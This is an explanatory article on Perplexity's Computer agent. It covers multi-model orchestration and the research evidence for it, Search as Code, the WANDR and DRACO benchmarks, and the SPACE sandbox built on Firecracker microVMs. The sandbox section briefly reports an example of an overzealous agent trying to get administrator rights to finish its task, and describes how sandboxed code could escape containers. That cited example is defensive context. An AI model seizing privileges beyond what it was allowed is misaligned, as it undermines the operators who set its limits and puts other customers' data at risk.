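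Perplexity brought the feature to Computer on 6 March for Max subscribers. The three models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the user chose the orchestrator that combined their answers. By August users could pick between two and eight models, including open-weight ones, and set the depth of analysis. Computer runs each model independently, then reports where the answers agree, where they differ and which points appear in only one. It can turn the comparison into a report or a set of slides.

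A user planning the Japan trip might ask whether a rail pass is worth its price. Two models might advise against it, while a third recommends it, assuming a side trip to Hiroshima. The disagreement is more useful than a vote because it shows that the answer depends on the route.

Agreement is harder to interpret. If three models each answered 10% of questions wrong, and their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong on only 2.8% of questions. But real models learn from much of the same text and may read the same web pages, so their errors can coincide. Suppose one bad source misleads all three on 5% of questions, and their remaining errors are independent, with each model still wrong 10% of the time overall. At least two would then be wrong on about 5.8% of questions, roughly twice as many, and in most of those cases all three would agree. A user with a lot at stake therefore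 has reason to open the sources even when every model agrees.

The comparison can introduce its own errors. The synthesizer is also a language model, and it may play down a correct objection that appears in only one answer. The user can guard against this by reading the separate answers, but doing so takes some of the time the feature was meant to save.

A council of three models also produces three answers and then a comparison, so it uses several times as much computing as a single reply. In its article, TechCrunch questioned how Perplexity could afford to offer that at a flat subscription price.

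## Whether many models do better than one

Perplexity justifies Computer's mix of models with an argument about how language models are developing. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models are specialising. Each is better at some kinds of work than at others, so they are not becoming interchangeable.
2. A real project needs several kinds of work, such as research, coding and writing.
3. A system that picks a model for each part will therefore do better than any single model.

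VentureBeat reports that at the launch briefing an executive praised Claude Opus 4.6's coding but called it "a terrible writer". Executives added that a marketing team would generally get better results from Gemini than from Claude, and that the reverse was true for an engineering team. In his interview with Goldman, Srinivas compared the product to a human team, which needs people with different strengths. A company blog post quoted by CIO Dive called orchestration across model families "the only way to build a system versatile enough" for real work. The Decoder's *Perplexity Computer bundles rival AI models into one agentic workflow system* called this argument convenient for a company that builds on other companies' models, though not necessarily wrong.

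The argument is plainly right for images and video, because a language model such as Claude Opus 4.6 cannot make a video. It is less clear that several language models do better than one. The executives' example only shows that two departments might want different models, and a company could buy both. Mixing models within one project helps only if the system usually picks the right model and loses little when one model passes work to another.

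### The usage data

Perplexity's main evidence is a change in how businesses used the models on its platform. The company told VentureBeat that two models handled more than 90% of enterprise tasks in January 2025, but by December no single model handled more than 25%. Srinivas also told Goldman that more than half of the company's enterprise users choose several models in a single workday.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the January figure is the combined share of two models and the December figure is the share of one. If two models had each handled 25% of tasks in December, their combined share would still have been half. Customers also had many more models to choose from by December, which would spread use across more models even if they chose at random.

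Perplexity's executives acknowledged that the company's routing drove part of the shift. A later VentureBeat article describes the January figure as queries "routing to just two models". Where Perplexity's software chose the model, the shares reflect the company's opinion of the models, so they are not independent evidence for that opinion.

A survey by the investment firm a16z, which does not have this problem, found that the share of enterprises testing or using at least three model families rose from 68% to 81% in under a year. But these companies may use each family in a different department. Usage is also a poor measure of quality. The same survey found that OpenAI's customers often keep using older models because they adopted them early and the models still work well enough.

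### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A project has 20 subtasks, and one strong language model could do all of them.

| Kind of work | Subtasks | Success rate of the strong model | Success rate of the best model for that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 8 | 90% | 94% |
| Coding | 6 | 95% | 95% |
| Writing | 6 | 85% | 93% |

The strong model alone completes 18.0 subtasks on average (8 × 0.90 + 6 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.85). Sending every subtask to the best model for it would raise the average to 18.8, a gain of 0.8 subtasks.

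Now suppose the orchestrator sends two subtasks to an unsuitable model, which lowers each subtask's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The mixed system then completes 0.4 fewer subtasks on average. Suppose also that it needs ten extra handovers, and that 3% of them lose a detail that ruins the subtask. That reduces the total by another 0.3, to 18.1, practically the same as the single model. If 10% of the handovers lost such a detail, the mixed system would complete 17.4 subtasks, fewer than the single model.

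The mixed system with careful handovers can do better than the strong model alone if the strong model has a serious weakness. If the strong model succeeded at only 60% of the writing, it would complete 16.5 subtasks, while the mixed system would still complete 18.1.

The average gain per subtask is g − m × d − h × f, where g is the gain from always choosing the best model, m is the share of subtasks sent to the wrong model, d is the loss on each of those, h is the number of extra handovers per subtask, and f is the share of handovers that ruin the work. In the first case, this is 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.005.

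*Raven* (2026), a paper by EverMind AI, which makes a competing multi-agent system, derives similar conditions by formal proof. A combined system can reliably do tasks that none of its members can do alone on the same budget if their skills are complementary, the handovers are compatible and planning errors stay within bounds. The paper adds that agents with individual limits do not necessarily have complementary strengths, since two models may be weak at the same thing.

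A single model can also divide its work among sub-agents, which introduces handovers too. Whether many agents do better than one is therefore a separate question from whether many models do better than one, and most experiments test only one of these questions.

### How well routers choose

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 21 datasets covering mathematics, coding, logic and other fields. It confirmed that different models lead in different fields, which supports Perplexity's first premise. It then tested ten ways of choosing a model for each question. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) summarises the average scores for the 20 small models in *LLMRouterBench*.

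| Way of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.79 |
| The best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| The best router tested | 71.94 |
| The best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.10 |
| A correct model for each question, if there was one | 91.64 |

The best router scored about 4 points higher than the best single model, while choosing models with perfect hindsight would have scored nearly 24 points higher. Routers did worst on questions that few models could answer. When no more than three models were right, two of the leading routers picked a correct one only about a quarter of the time. However, the perfect-hindsight score is somewhat inflated by lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^20).

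Choosing one model per dataset would have worked slightly better than any of the routers, so most of the available benefit seems to come from broad rules, such as using one model for mathematics and another for code. Perplexity's defaults for each kind of job could provide much of that benefit without a sophisticated router.

With 13 leading models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the strongest single model in the test, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. The commercial service OpenRouter scored 24.7% lower, but it chose from a different, larger pool of models. Li and colleagues also found that adding models soon brought little benefit, and that a small, well-chosen pool could beat a larger random one. The number of models in Computer is therefore a poor guide to its quality.

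*Routeability Before Routing* (2026) tested 66 models on four benchmarks and found that routers with common improvements did not consistently beat the best single model. The clearest gains were in some tests on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. On many questions, several models tie for the best score, so it makes no difference which of them the router picks.

All these tests use separate questions with fixed scoring, so the percentages do not apply to a month-long project. A wrong choice early in a project can spoil later work, which makes routing errors more harmful. But an orchestrator can also inspect a bad draft and try another model, which a router that chooses only once per question cannot do. The advantage of broad rules is more likely to apply to a project, because projects also contain recognisable kinds of work.

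### One agent or several

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of guiding a customer-service agent through a fixed procedure, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent in both. In the first, the orchestration software LangGraph gave the model instructions for one step at a time and made an extra model call at each branch to choose the next step. In the second, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt and guided itself.

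The researchers ran 200 simulated conversations per version in each of three domains, with a language model playing the customer and another grading the results.

| Domain | Steps in the procedure | Failures with LangGraph | Failures with the whole procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 24% | 11.5% |
| Zoom technical support | 14 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 17% | 5% |

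On a five-point scale, the self-guided agent's average scores ranged from 4.53 to 5.00 across the criteria, and the orchestrated agent's from 4.17 to 4.84. Claude had graded a model made by its own company, so the researchers repeated the grading with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored the self-guided agent significantly higher in 11 of 15 comparisons and the orchestrated agent significantly higher in none, although the difference in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared. The self-guided agent cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation because every call included the full procedure.

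This experiment is weak evidence against Computer. Computer's orchestrator is a model that reads the whole request and writes its own plan, so it resembles the winning version in that respect. The experiment also used one model throughout, so it did not test mixing models. Its lesson for open-ended projects is that a model does worse when it sees only part of the job, which also applies to a sub-agent with a short brief.

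*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) studied larger jobs, with 10 to 1,000 subtasks. A model received a chart of the subtasks and their dependencies, assigned the subtasks to agents, and specified how much of each result to pass on. A simulator then calculated the quality of the outcome without running the agents.

A team of agents had the largest advantage over a single agent when each agent's context was small. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per agent, the team scored 0.725 for quality and the single agent scored 0.423, because the single agent had to keep compressing its notes. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the team scored 0.859 and the single agent 0.852. Some models in Computer now accept a million tokens, so many ordinary jobs would fit in one agent's context.

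Passing results between agents mattered more than the number of agents. In jobs with 100 subtasks, the number of agents barely correlated with quality (−0.02), while the share of needed results that the plan passed on had a correlation of 0.61. In jobs with 1,000 subtasks, Claude Opus 4.8's plans passed on only 44% of those results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's passed on all of them. The simulated scores correlated at 0.816 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, but this was based on only six models, and leaving one out lowered the correlation to 0.42. Ren and colleagues also supplied the subtasks, whereas Computer has to divide the work itself.

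A team also uses more computing than one agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) did this with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 0.015 higher than one agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). With two to three times the computing, the team only tied with the single agent. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that its multi-agent research system did 90.2% better than a single agent, but the system used many more tokens.

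The type of task probably explains part of this difference. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that teams tend to help when a task splits into independent parts, like the lookups for the Japan trip, and can hurt when the steps depend closely on one another.

### Mixed teams in the same harness

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft, is the closest test of Perplexity's argument. The researchers had one model, the planner, make a plan and another, the executor, carry it out with tools. They tested all 16 planner-executor combinations of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 in the same harness, so differences in prompts and tools could not explain the results.

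They compared each mixed team with the result of splitting the same budget between the two single-model teams. For example, suppose one single-model team solves 40% of tasks at $0.10 each and the other solves 60% at $0.30 each. A mixed team that costs $0.20 per task would have to beat 50%, the result of dividing the tasks evenly between the two. If it solved 58%, its gain would be 8 points, although the more expensive single-model team would still solve more tasks.

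| Benchmark | Work | Largest gain from mixing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWEBench-Lite | Fixing software | 44 |
| MCP-Atlas | General tool use | 27.8 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Competition mathematics | 16.7 |
| MedAgentBench | Clinical record systems | 12.4 |
| FinanceBench | Questions on financial documents | About 0 |

The gains depended on which model had which role. On SWEBench-Lite, the 44-point gain came from using GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor. With the roles reversed, the pair did 8.1 points worse than the split budget. Claude Opus 4.6 as planner with GLM-5.1 as executor did 36 points worse. On FinanceBench, all four models had similar scores, so there was little to gain from mixing them.

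On MCP-Atlas the researchers added a verifier, which checks the plan before the executor starts. A team of GLM-5.1 as planner, GPT-5.4 as verifier and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor solved 83.8% of the tasks at $0.039 each. Teams that used one of these models in all three roles solved between 68.7% and 72.4%. This is the best evidence for Perplexity's conclusion, because the mixed team beat the single-model teams outright. But the researchers chose the executor and planners partly by their earlier scores on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the winning team's score. When GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 swapped roles, the score fell to 75.3%, so most of the advantage depended on giving each model the right role, which had to be found by testing.

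The same study shows that a better orchestrator is not always the best use of money. On FinanceBench, the researchers replaced a small Qwen model with a larger one in each role.

| Share of tasks solved | Small executor | Large executor |
|---|---|---|
| Small planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Large planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

The larger executor raised the score by 34.3 points, averaged over the two planners, while the larger planner lowered it by 5.7, averaged over the two executors. On MedAgentBench, however, the larger planner added 29 points and the larger executor only 3. Paying for a stronger orchestrator in Computer may therefore help a lot with some kinds of job and not at all with others.

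Mixing models can also save money even when it doesn't raise quality. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that a mixed team of 17 agents came within 1.4 points of a strong single-model team of five at 70% lower cost. Adding planners kept improving the results, but beyond four workers, extra programmers mostly split the code into more files for the lead agent to combine.

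Several models can also answer the same question, as in Model Council. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Three models that debated for three rounds did no better than a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same models. The vote clearly beat the best single small model, but adding more model families did not help once the researchers accounted for how strong the individual models were. Computer's council also has its models answer separately, but it merges their answers instead of counting votes.

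Even mixing models at random sometimes helps. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which each call went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The mixed version beat both single-model versions in three of four team designs and lost to GPT-4o-mini alone in the fourth. These are old models, and the experiment's results don't include how much computing each version used. Choosing models deliberately should work better, but according to *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), most teams are still assembled by rules of thumb such as mixing model families.

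### The case for mixing in late 2026

The mixed-team experiment by Jiang and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.6, but Computer now offers stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Newer models could weaken the case for mixing if one becomes the best at nearly everything, or if several become good enough that the choice between them rarely matters, as on FinanceBench.

Perplexity's own announcements contain signs of the second. In August it reported that Grok 4.6 matched Claude Fable 5 on a search benchmark at little more than a third of the cost. That is a good reason to offer both models, but it holds only if they are interchangeable for that work, which contradicts Perplexity's first premise. By then the company had also made OpenAI models the default for orchestration, sub-agents and scheduled tasks. It evidently considers one company's models good enough for many ordinary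 jobs, despite its claim that mixing model families is the only way.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Perplexity's. Mixing models is necessary for media, often saves money, and can improve long jobs with many tool calls if someone has measured which model suits each role. If one strong model can hold a job in its context and do it well throughout, using several may add only cost and errors when models hand work to each other.

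No public test appears to compare Computer with a single model in the same harness. Comparing it with Claude Cowork would not isolate the effect of using many models, because the two products also differ in search, tools and prompts. For a proper test, testers would need to run the same projects through Computer with normal routing and again with one language model in every text role, under the same credit limit. They would also need to repeat each project several times and grade the work without knowing which version produced it. Customers can approximate the single-model version with the Custom setting, but the sub-agents may still use their own default model.

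## How Computer searches the web

Most of the models in Computer belong to other companies, but the search engine is Perplexity's own. Since June 2026, Computer's agents have used it by writing short programs that each run many searches, discard most of the results and print what is left, instead of sending queries one at a time. Perplexity calls this Search as Code.

### The ordinary search loop

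An agent normally searches the web in the same loop it uses for its other tools. The model writes a query, reads the results and writes the next query. One or two rounds are enough to find a museum's opening hours, but a job that needs hundreds of facts may take hundreds of rounds, and the results pile up in the model's context.

The cost rises faster than the number of searches because the model processes its whole context again at every step. If each search adds r tokens and the agent makes n searches, the total input is r + 2r + … + nr, or r × n(n + 1) / 2. At 5,000 tokens per search, ten searches add 50,000 tokens to the context, but the model processes a total of 275,000. With twenty searches, the total is 1.05 million. Model providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, but that text still takes up room in the context.

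Real jobs use similar amounts. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI products, ran the loop with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and several search services. The model had up to 25 turns per task, and each search returned at most ten results. In the runs that the company describes in detail, the model made about 9 to 14 searches and used 169,000 to 392,000 tokens per task.

The loop makes sense when each result determines the next query. For example, an agent tracing a company's ownership may have to identify the parent company before it can look for the parent's shareholders. But *OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of a research task doesn't require the model to decide what to search for next. Software can merge lists or filter passages without sending every intermediate result back to the model.

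### A program in place of the loop

Perplexity introduced Search as Code on 1 June 2026. In a post collected in PulseAugur's *Perplexity AI launches "Search as Code" for agents*, the company said that Search as Code was already the default in Computer.

*Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines*, from The Decoder, describes three layers. The model chooses a strategy and writes a Python program, which runs in a sandbox. A software kit lets the program call individual functions of Perplexity's search engine, whereas an ordinary search service combines these functions into one fixed sequence.

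For the marketing manager's price comparison, the program might look like this in simplified form:

```
firms   = [Firm A, Firm B, Firm C, Firm D, Firm E]
queries = [firm + " official pricing" for each firm]

pages   = fan_out(retrieve, queries)     # five searches at the same time
pages   = filter(pages, keep only the firm's own website)
pages   = remove_duplicates(pages)
pages   = rerank(pages, "current monthly price")
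prices  = extract_fields(pages, [firm, plan, price, date])

save(pages)
print(prices)
print(firms without a price)
```

The program may go through dozens of pages, but only the output of the last two lines enters the model's context. If Firm D has no price, the model can write a second program for that firm alone. The saved pages stay in the sandbox in case a later step needs them. For a quick question, the model can still run an ordinary search.

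Perplexity also tested Rust, TypeScript and Bash before choosing Python, according to WinBuzzer's *Perplexity Lets AI Agents Write Their Own Search Code* (2026). WinBuzzer adds that the scripts can show which pages a search covered and which it discarded, but teams then have to review the code. In the example, the filter would drop a price list that Firm B keeps on a separate domain. The model would never receive that page and might report an older price from the main site instead.

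### The case of the 200 vulnerabilities

Perplexity demonstrated the method on a security task. An agent had to document 200 critical software vulnerabilities published between 2023 and 2025, each with its own CVE number (its public identifier). For each one, it had to find the vendor's official advisory, the affected product and the exact version that fixed the flaw. News articles and blog posts did not count.

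With the ordinary loop, even one search per vulnerability would mean 200 rounds. At 5,000 tokens each, the results would come to a million tokens, as much as the largest models in Computer can take in. The model instead wrote a script with three stages:

1. The script ran searches in parallel, with queries adapted to the way vendors such as Mozilla and Google format their security bulletins.
2. It checked the collected records for gaps and ran narrower searches to fill them.
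3. It compared each record with a schema, a list of required fields and their formats, to verify that the CVE number, the product and the fixed version matched.

Perplexity reported 100% accuracy with 85.1% fewer tokens than its standard search system used. The Decoder reports that competing systems got less than a quarter of the data right.

The task suits the method unusually well because every vulnerability has a unique number, large vendors publish in regular formats, and no record depends on another. A study of small competitors with similar names would leave more decisions to the model. Perplexity also chose and graded this task itself, so the 85% saving is more likely a good case than a typical one.

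Savings were smaller in an outside test. Liu and colleagues, at universities in Beijing and Singapore, built an open-source version of the idea and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They compared it with Codex's built-in web search, using GPT-5.6 Luna in both cases. The tasks came from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, and WideSearch, in which the agent must fill in whole tables.

| Average per task | BrowseComp, built-in search | BrowseComp, search by code | WideSearch, built-in search | WideSearch, search by code |
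|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 82.3% | 85.2% | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Time | 473 s | 330 s | 767 s | 540 s |
| Model cost | $0.143 | $0.091 | $0.186 | $0.163 |

Token use fell by 37.8% on BrowseComp and 13.8% on WideSearch. The gain in accuracy on BrowseComp could be due to chance. Of the 23 questions that only one version solved, search by code solved 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 40% of the time if the two were equally good. The two versions also used different search engines, and the cost figures exclude the engines' fees. Perplexity has not published the full design of Search as Code, so Liu and colleagues tested the general idea rather than the system Computer uses.

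### The five-benchmark comparison

At launch, Perplexity compared Search as Code on five benchmarks with products from OpenAI, Anthropic and two search companies, Exa and Parallel. Other organisations had built four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Built by | Tasks | Result reported by Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | Google DeepMind | 900 questions whose answers are lists | First, with 0.871; Anthropic 0.815 |
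| BrowseComp | OpenAI | Facts that are hard to find | First |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Expert questions in many subjects | Tied with OpenAI |
| WideSearch | Ryan Wong and colleagues | 200 tables to fill in | First |
| WANDR | Perplexity | Large collections with evidence | First, with 0.386; next best 0.152 |

Perplexity also reported that its cost per task on DeepSearchQA was nearly half of Anthropic's. Search as Code scored 19.8 points higher than Perplexity's older search system on DeepSearchQA, 12 points higher on WANDR and 5.5 points higher on BrowseComp. These gains are better evidence about the method than the rankings are, because the rivals' systems differ in many other ways.

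No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison, but some have tested Perplexity's search engine by itself. In August, OpenRouter tested the same models with different search engines. The models could read only excerpts from the results and had no tools for running code. On *WideSearch*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.0% on table items with Perplexity's engine and 81.8% with OpenAI's. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 77.4%, also came with Perplexity's engine, while the best on DeepSearchQA, 77.0%, came with Parallel's.

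Perplexity's engine also led Artificial Analysis's search index for a time in the second half of the year, with 80 points. By 27 November the top product in the index had 86. The engine is therefore strong even without Search as Code, but it doesn't have a clear lead.

Public benchmarks also overstate how well agents search. Liu and colleagues excluded 64 of their 400 tasks because an agent had come across the answers in benchmark material. According to WinBuzzer, search agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp, a test of recent facts. This is probably because models answer many older questions partly from their training data. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepWeb-Bench* that the leading research products now score so high on existing tests that they are hard to tell apart.

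### WANDR

WANDR, short for "Wide ANd Deep Research", is much harder. Perplexity built its 500 tasks from anonymised patterns in real use and later published the benchmark. Each task requires a large collection of entries, each with its own evidence. A typical task requires about 50 entries and 245 records, and the whole benchmark requires 170,495.

In one task, the agent must find at least 70 US companies that first announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company, it must supply one page confirming the appointment and another confirming the stock listing, so the task requires at least 140 records. Each record contains the item, a web address, excerpts from the page and the answer. The grader reopens each page and checks that the excerpts appear there and support every part of the claim.

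The score, F1, combines precision (P), the share of the agent's submitted results that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the required results that it found. The formula is 2PR / (P + R). If a task requires 70 companies and the agent returns 50, of which 40 are correct, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.57 and its F1 is 0.67. WANDR's soft F1 gives partial credit for an entry with some correct records, while hard F1 counts an entry only if all its records are correct.

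Perplexity ran six commercial systems on all 500 tasks. The scores come from gmagazine, which republished a MarkTechPost article about the release.

| System | Soft F1 | Hard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, with Search as Code | 0.363 | 0.133 |
| Anthropic | 0.249 | 0.072 |
| Best of the other four | 0.121 | 0.035 |

Perplexity's system used an average of 3.82 million tokens and $5.20 per task, so even a program that filters its results can be expensive. Its soft F1 rose to 0.447 at a higher effort setting. Perplexity's lead over the next system was about half what the company had reported in June, possibly because the tasks or the rival systems had changed since then.

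The share of correct facts can be higher than a hard F1 of 0.133 suggests, because errors add up across the records in an entry, as they do over the steps of a long job. If an agent gets 80% of records right and the errors are independent, only 33% of entries with five records will be completely correct (0.8^5). A record can also fail when its answer is true but the excerpt does not prove it. A team checking a company before buying it would still have to look for the missing proof.

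Outsiders can run Perplexity's WANDR benchmark, but a full run can be very expensive, according to the setup instructions. At $5.20 per task, testing Perplexity's system alone would cost $2,600 before grading. The grader uses an OpenAI model as judge and Perplexity's own service to fetch pages. If that service cannot open a page that a rival's agent could read, the rival may lose credit for a correct record. No independent run of the full benchmark appears to have been published.

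### Deep Research and DRACO

WANDR tests large collections, but many users want a report. Since 14 February 2025, Perplexity has offered Deep Research, a mode that searches for several minutes and writes a report with citations. Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research* that Google and OpenAI already had products with almost the same name that did effectively the same thing.

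In February 2026, Perplexity moved Deep Research to Claude Opus 4.5 and released DRACO, a benchmark for deep research reports (Çıtak, 2026, *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration*). The DRACO team included Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School, according to the school's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard*.

*DRACO* (2026) presents 100 tasks in ten fields, including finance, law, medicine and shopping. The team started with 1,000 real requests from September and October 2025 that had left users dissatisfied. A language model removed personal details and made the requests clearer and broader. The team then filtered them and selected the final 100.

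Twenty-six experts helped write the marking schemes, which have 39 criteria per task on average. About half concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover depth, presentation and citations. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet. A report's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all positive weights. Criteria for harmful content have negative weights, as low as −500 for dangerous medical recommendations.

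The requests probably did not favour Perplexity, since they came from its own dissatisfied users and the team sent a task back for revision whenever Perplexity Deep Research scored above 90% on it. But the company ran the comparison itself, and it had presumably been improving its product for the same kinds of request. The researchers graded every report with three judge models.

| Score by judge model | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
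|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search and code | 42.7% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 67.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search and code | 31.9% | 46.7% | 58.7% |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 37.8% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, with o3 | 31.7% | 52.1% | 49.4% |

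The most useful comparison tests the same Claude model in Perplexity's product and with Anthropic's ordinary tools. Perplexity's harness and search added 11 to 21 points with Opus 4.5, depending on the judge, but only 5 to 11 with the improved Opus 4.6.

Other companies have since used DRACO, mostly to grade their own models. Their scores are not comparable with Perplexity's because the companies used different judges. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a page that collects the results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% with one judge and 58.8% with another. Gemini 3 Pro, the main judge in the original test, is no longer available, so nobody can repeat that test exactly.

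In a different benchmark, *DRBench Pro* (2026), OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered more of the required material than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, reversing part of the ranking. But Sonar is the version Perplexity sells to developers, not the one in Computer.

### Deep Research inside Computer

Perplexity moved Deep Research into Computer in June 2026, at first for Max subscribers. In a post quoted in PulseAugur's *Perplexity AI integrates Deep Research into Computer agent*, Srinivas called it "a native skill", meaning Computer can use it without a separate request.

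The new version plans the research, writes search programs and can run thousands of retrieval steps in parallel. It can combine the results with the user's files and with paid sources such as PitchBook, a database of private companies. It can present its findings as a report, a slide deck, a dashboard or a live spreadsheet.

gmagazine reproduces Perplexity's published scores for the old and new versions. Scores rose from 36.4% to 50.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 40.7% to 83.8% on BrowseComp, and from 81.9% to 85.0% on DeepSearchQA. Most of the BrowseComp gain probably came from changes other than Search as Code, such as better models or longer searches, because Search as Code added only 5.5 points on that benchmark in the launch comparison.

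### Missing items and weak citations

Search as Code reduces the resources needed to look for more items, but it does not guarantee a complete list. In WANDR, all six systems had lower recall than precision. On average, they delivered 61% to 95% of the required top-level entries, such as the companies in the appointments task. Most of the shortfall came from submitting too few entries, not from duplicates.

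In OpenRouter's WideSearch test, which used the ordinary loop, even the best-scoring setup left at least one error or omission in 79 of 100 tables. One run had to list six clinics near Fresno, California, but it found only three and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one of them.

Citations are the other main weakness. For Perplexity's system in WANDR, 41.4% of the pages lacked something the task required, and 57.5% of the excerpts did not support the full claim. In the appointments task, for example, a genuine and relevant page on a company's website might name the new finance chief but not give the announcement date, so it would not show that the appointment belongs on the list. The system's soft F1 was 0.531 when the grader checked only whether it had found suitable pages, and 0.363 under the full check.

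The same weakness appeared in DRACO before the move to Computer. With Opus 4.6, Perplexity Deep Research scored 90.3% for presentation but 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citations. A reader can catch a bad citation by opening the link and looking for each part of the claim, but catching an omission requires a separate list to compare with, or at least a good idea of how many items there should be.

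## The sandbox: where the work runs and what it protects

All the code that Computer's agents write runs in a sandbox, from their search programs to a script that turns the marketing manager's price table into slides. Usually nobody reads this code before it runs, so Perplexity has to plan for some of it being harmful.

### Why an agent needs its own machine

An agent can cause damage even when nobody is attacking it. AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a conference talk, gives the example of an overzealous agent that tries to get administrator rights to finish its task. On a cloud machine that serves several customers, a program that breaks out of its own area could expose other customers' data.

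Containers are the usual way to separate programs on a shared machine. Each container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and devices. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts the containers, can let a program escape its container. Trivedi (2026), in *How I built sandboxes that boot in 28ms using Firecracker snapshots*, describes having second thoughts about containers after four flaws in runc, a common program for starting them, were disclosed in 2024 and 2025.

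A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. A program that takes over this kernel still controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host or another customer's virtual machine, it must exploit a second flaw in the software or hardware that keeps the machines apart. Such flaws exist but are rarer than kernel flaws.

Traditional virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Firecracker, an open-source program that creates much smaller virtual machines, called microVMs, for services that run many customers' code. A microVM has only the few simulated devices it needs, which makes it quick to start and leaves attackers less code to exploit.

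### From pods to SPACE

NeuronFeed describes Perplexity's earlier setup, which the company also offered to developers as the Sandbox API. Each session ran in its own pod, a group of one or more containers managed by Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. The pod had a persistent file system, so a price table saved in one step was still there when a later step built the slides. A background program handled every request to read or write a file and tracked changes.

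Perplexity announced the replacement, SPACE, on 15 July 2026. Zieminski writes in *What Is Perplexity SPACE?* (2026) that the name stands for "Sandboxed Platform for Agentic Code Execution" and that all Computer sessions have run on it since that date. SPACE is unrelated to Perplexity Spaces, the old name of a collaboration feature. According to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026), Perplexity first looked at ready-made sandboxes, but some left passwords and keys exposed and others worked well only for short jobs.

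Every task in SPACE runs in a Firecracker microVM, but this may not have been new. The independent guide *Perplexity Computer* already described commands running in a Firecracker machine in early 2026. In a post from 13 May, copied by traeai, Perplexity wrote that each task had its own "hardware-isolated sandbox". Kubernetes can run a pod inside a microVM, which would explain the different descriptions. In that case, SPACE mainly improved long sessions and credential handling, and changed the isolation less.

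Perplexity also wanted to create and remove sandboxes within moments, so it starts new ones from a pool of partly prepared environments with common software already on disk. Fast starts matter most when a job opens many sandboxes. In the week before the announcement, SPACE handled more than 1.25 million sandbox creations and 11.9 million reconnections to existing sandboxes, or between nine and ten reconnections for each creation. Reconnection time may therefore matter more to users than creation time.

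### Pausing, resuming and branching

SPACE can pause a task by taking a snapshot of its machine. According to AWS engineer Brooker (2025), Firecracker saves the machine's memory, processor registers and device state to a file, from which it can create a new machine in the same condition. A program that was halfway through a list of web pages can continue with the next one. Brooker gives the example of a database server that normally takes perhaps a couple of hundred milliseconds to start, and says restoring it from a snapshot is orders of magnitude faster.

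According to SiliconANGLE, SPACE can save a task's files and live memory as often as once a minute and keep them for up to a week. The sandbox exists only as long as the work needs it, but the session around it can continue in a new one. If the marketing manager has to ask a colleague which of a competitor's products to compare, the task can wait until the answer arrives on Friday.

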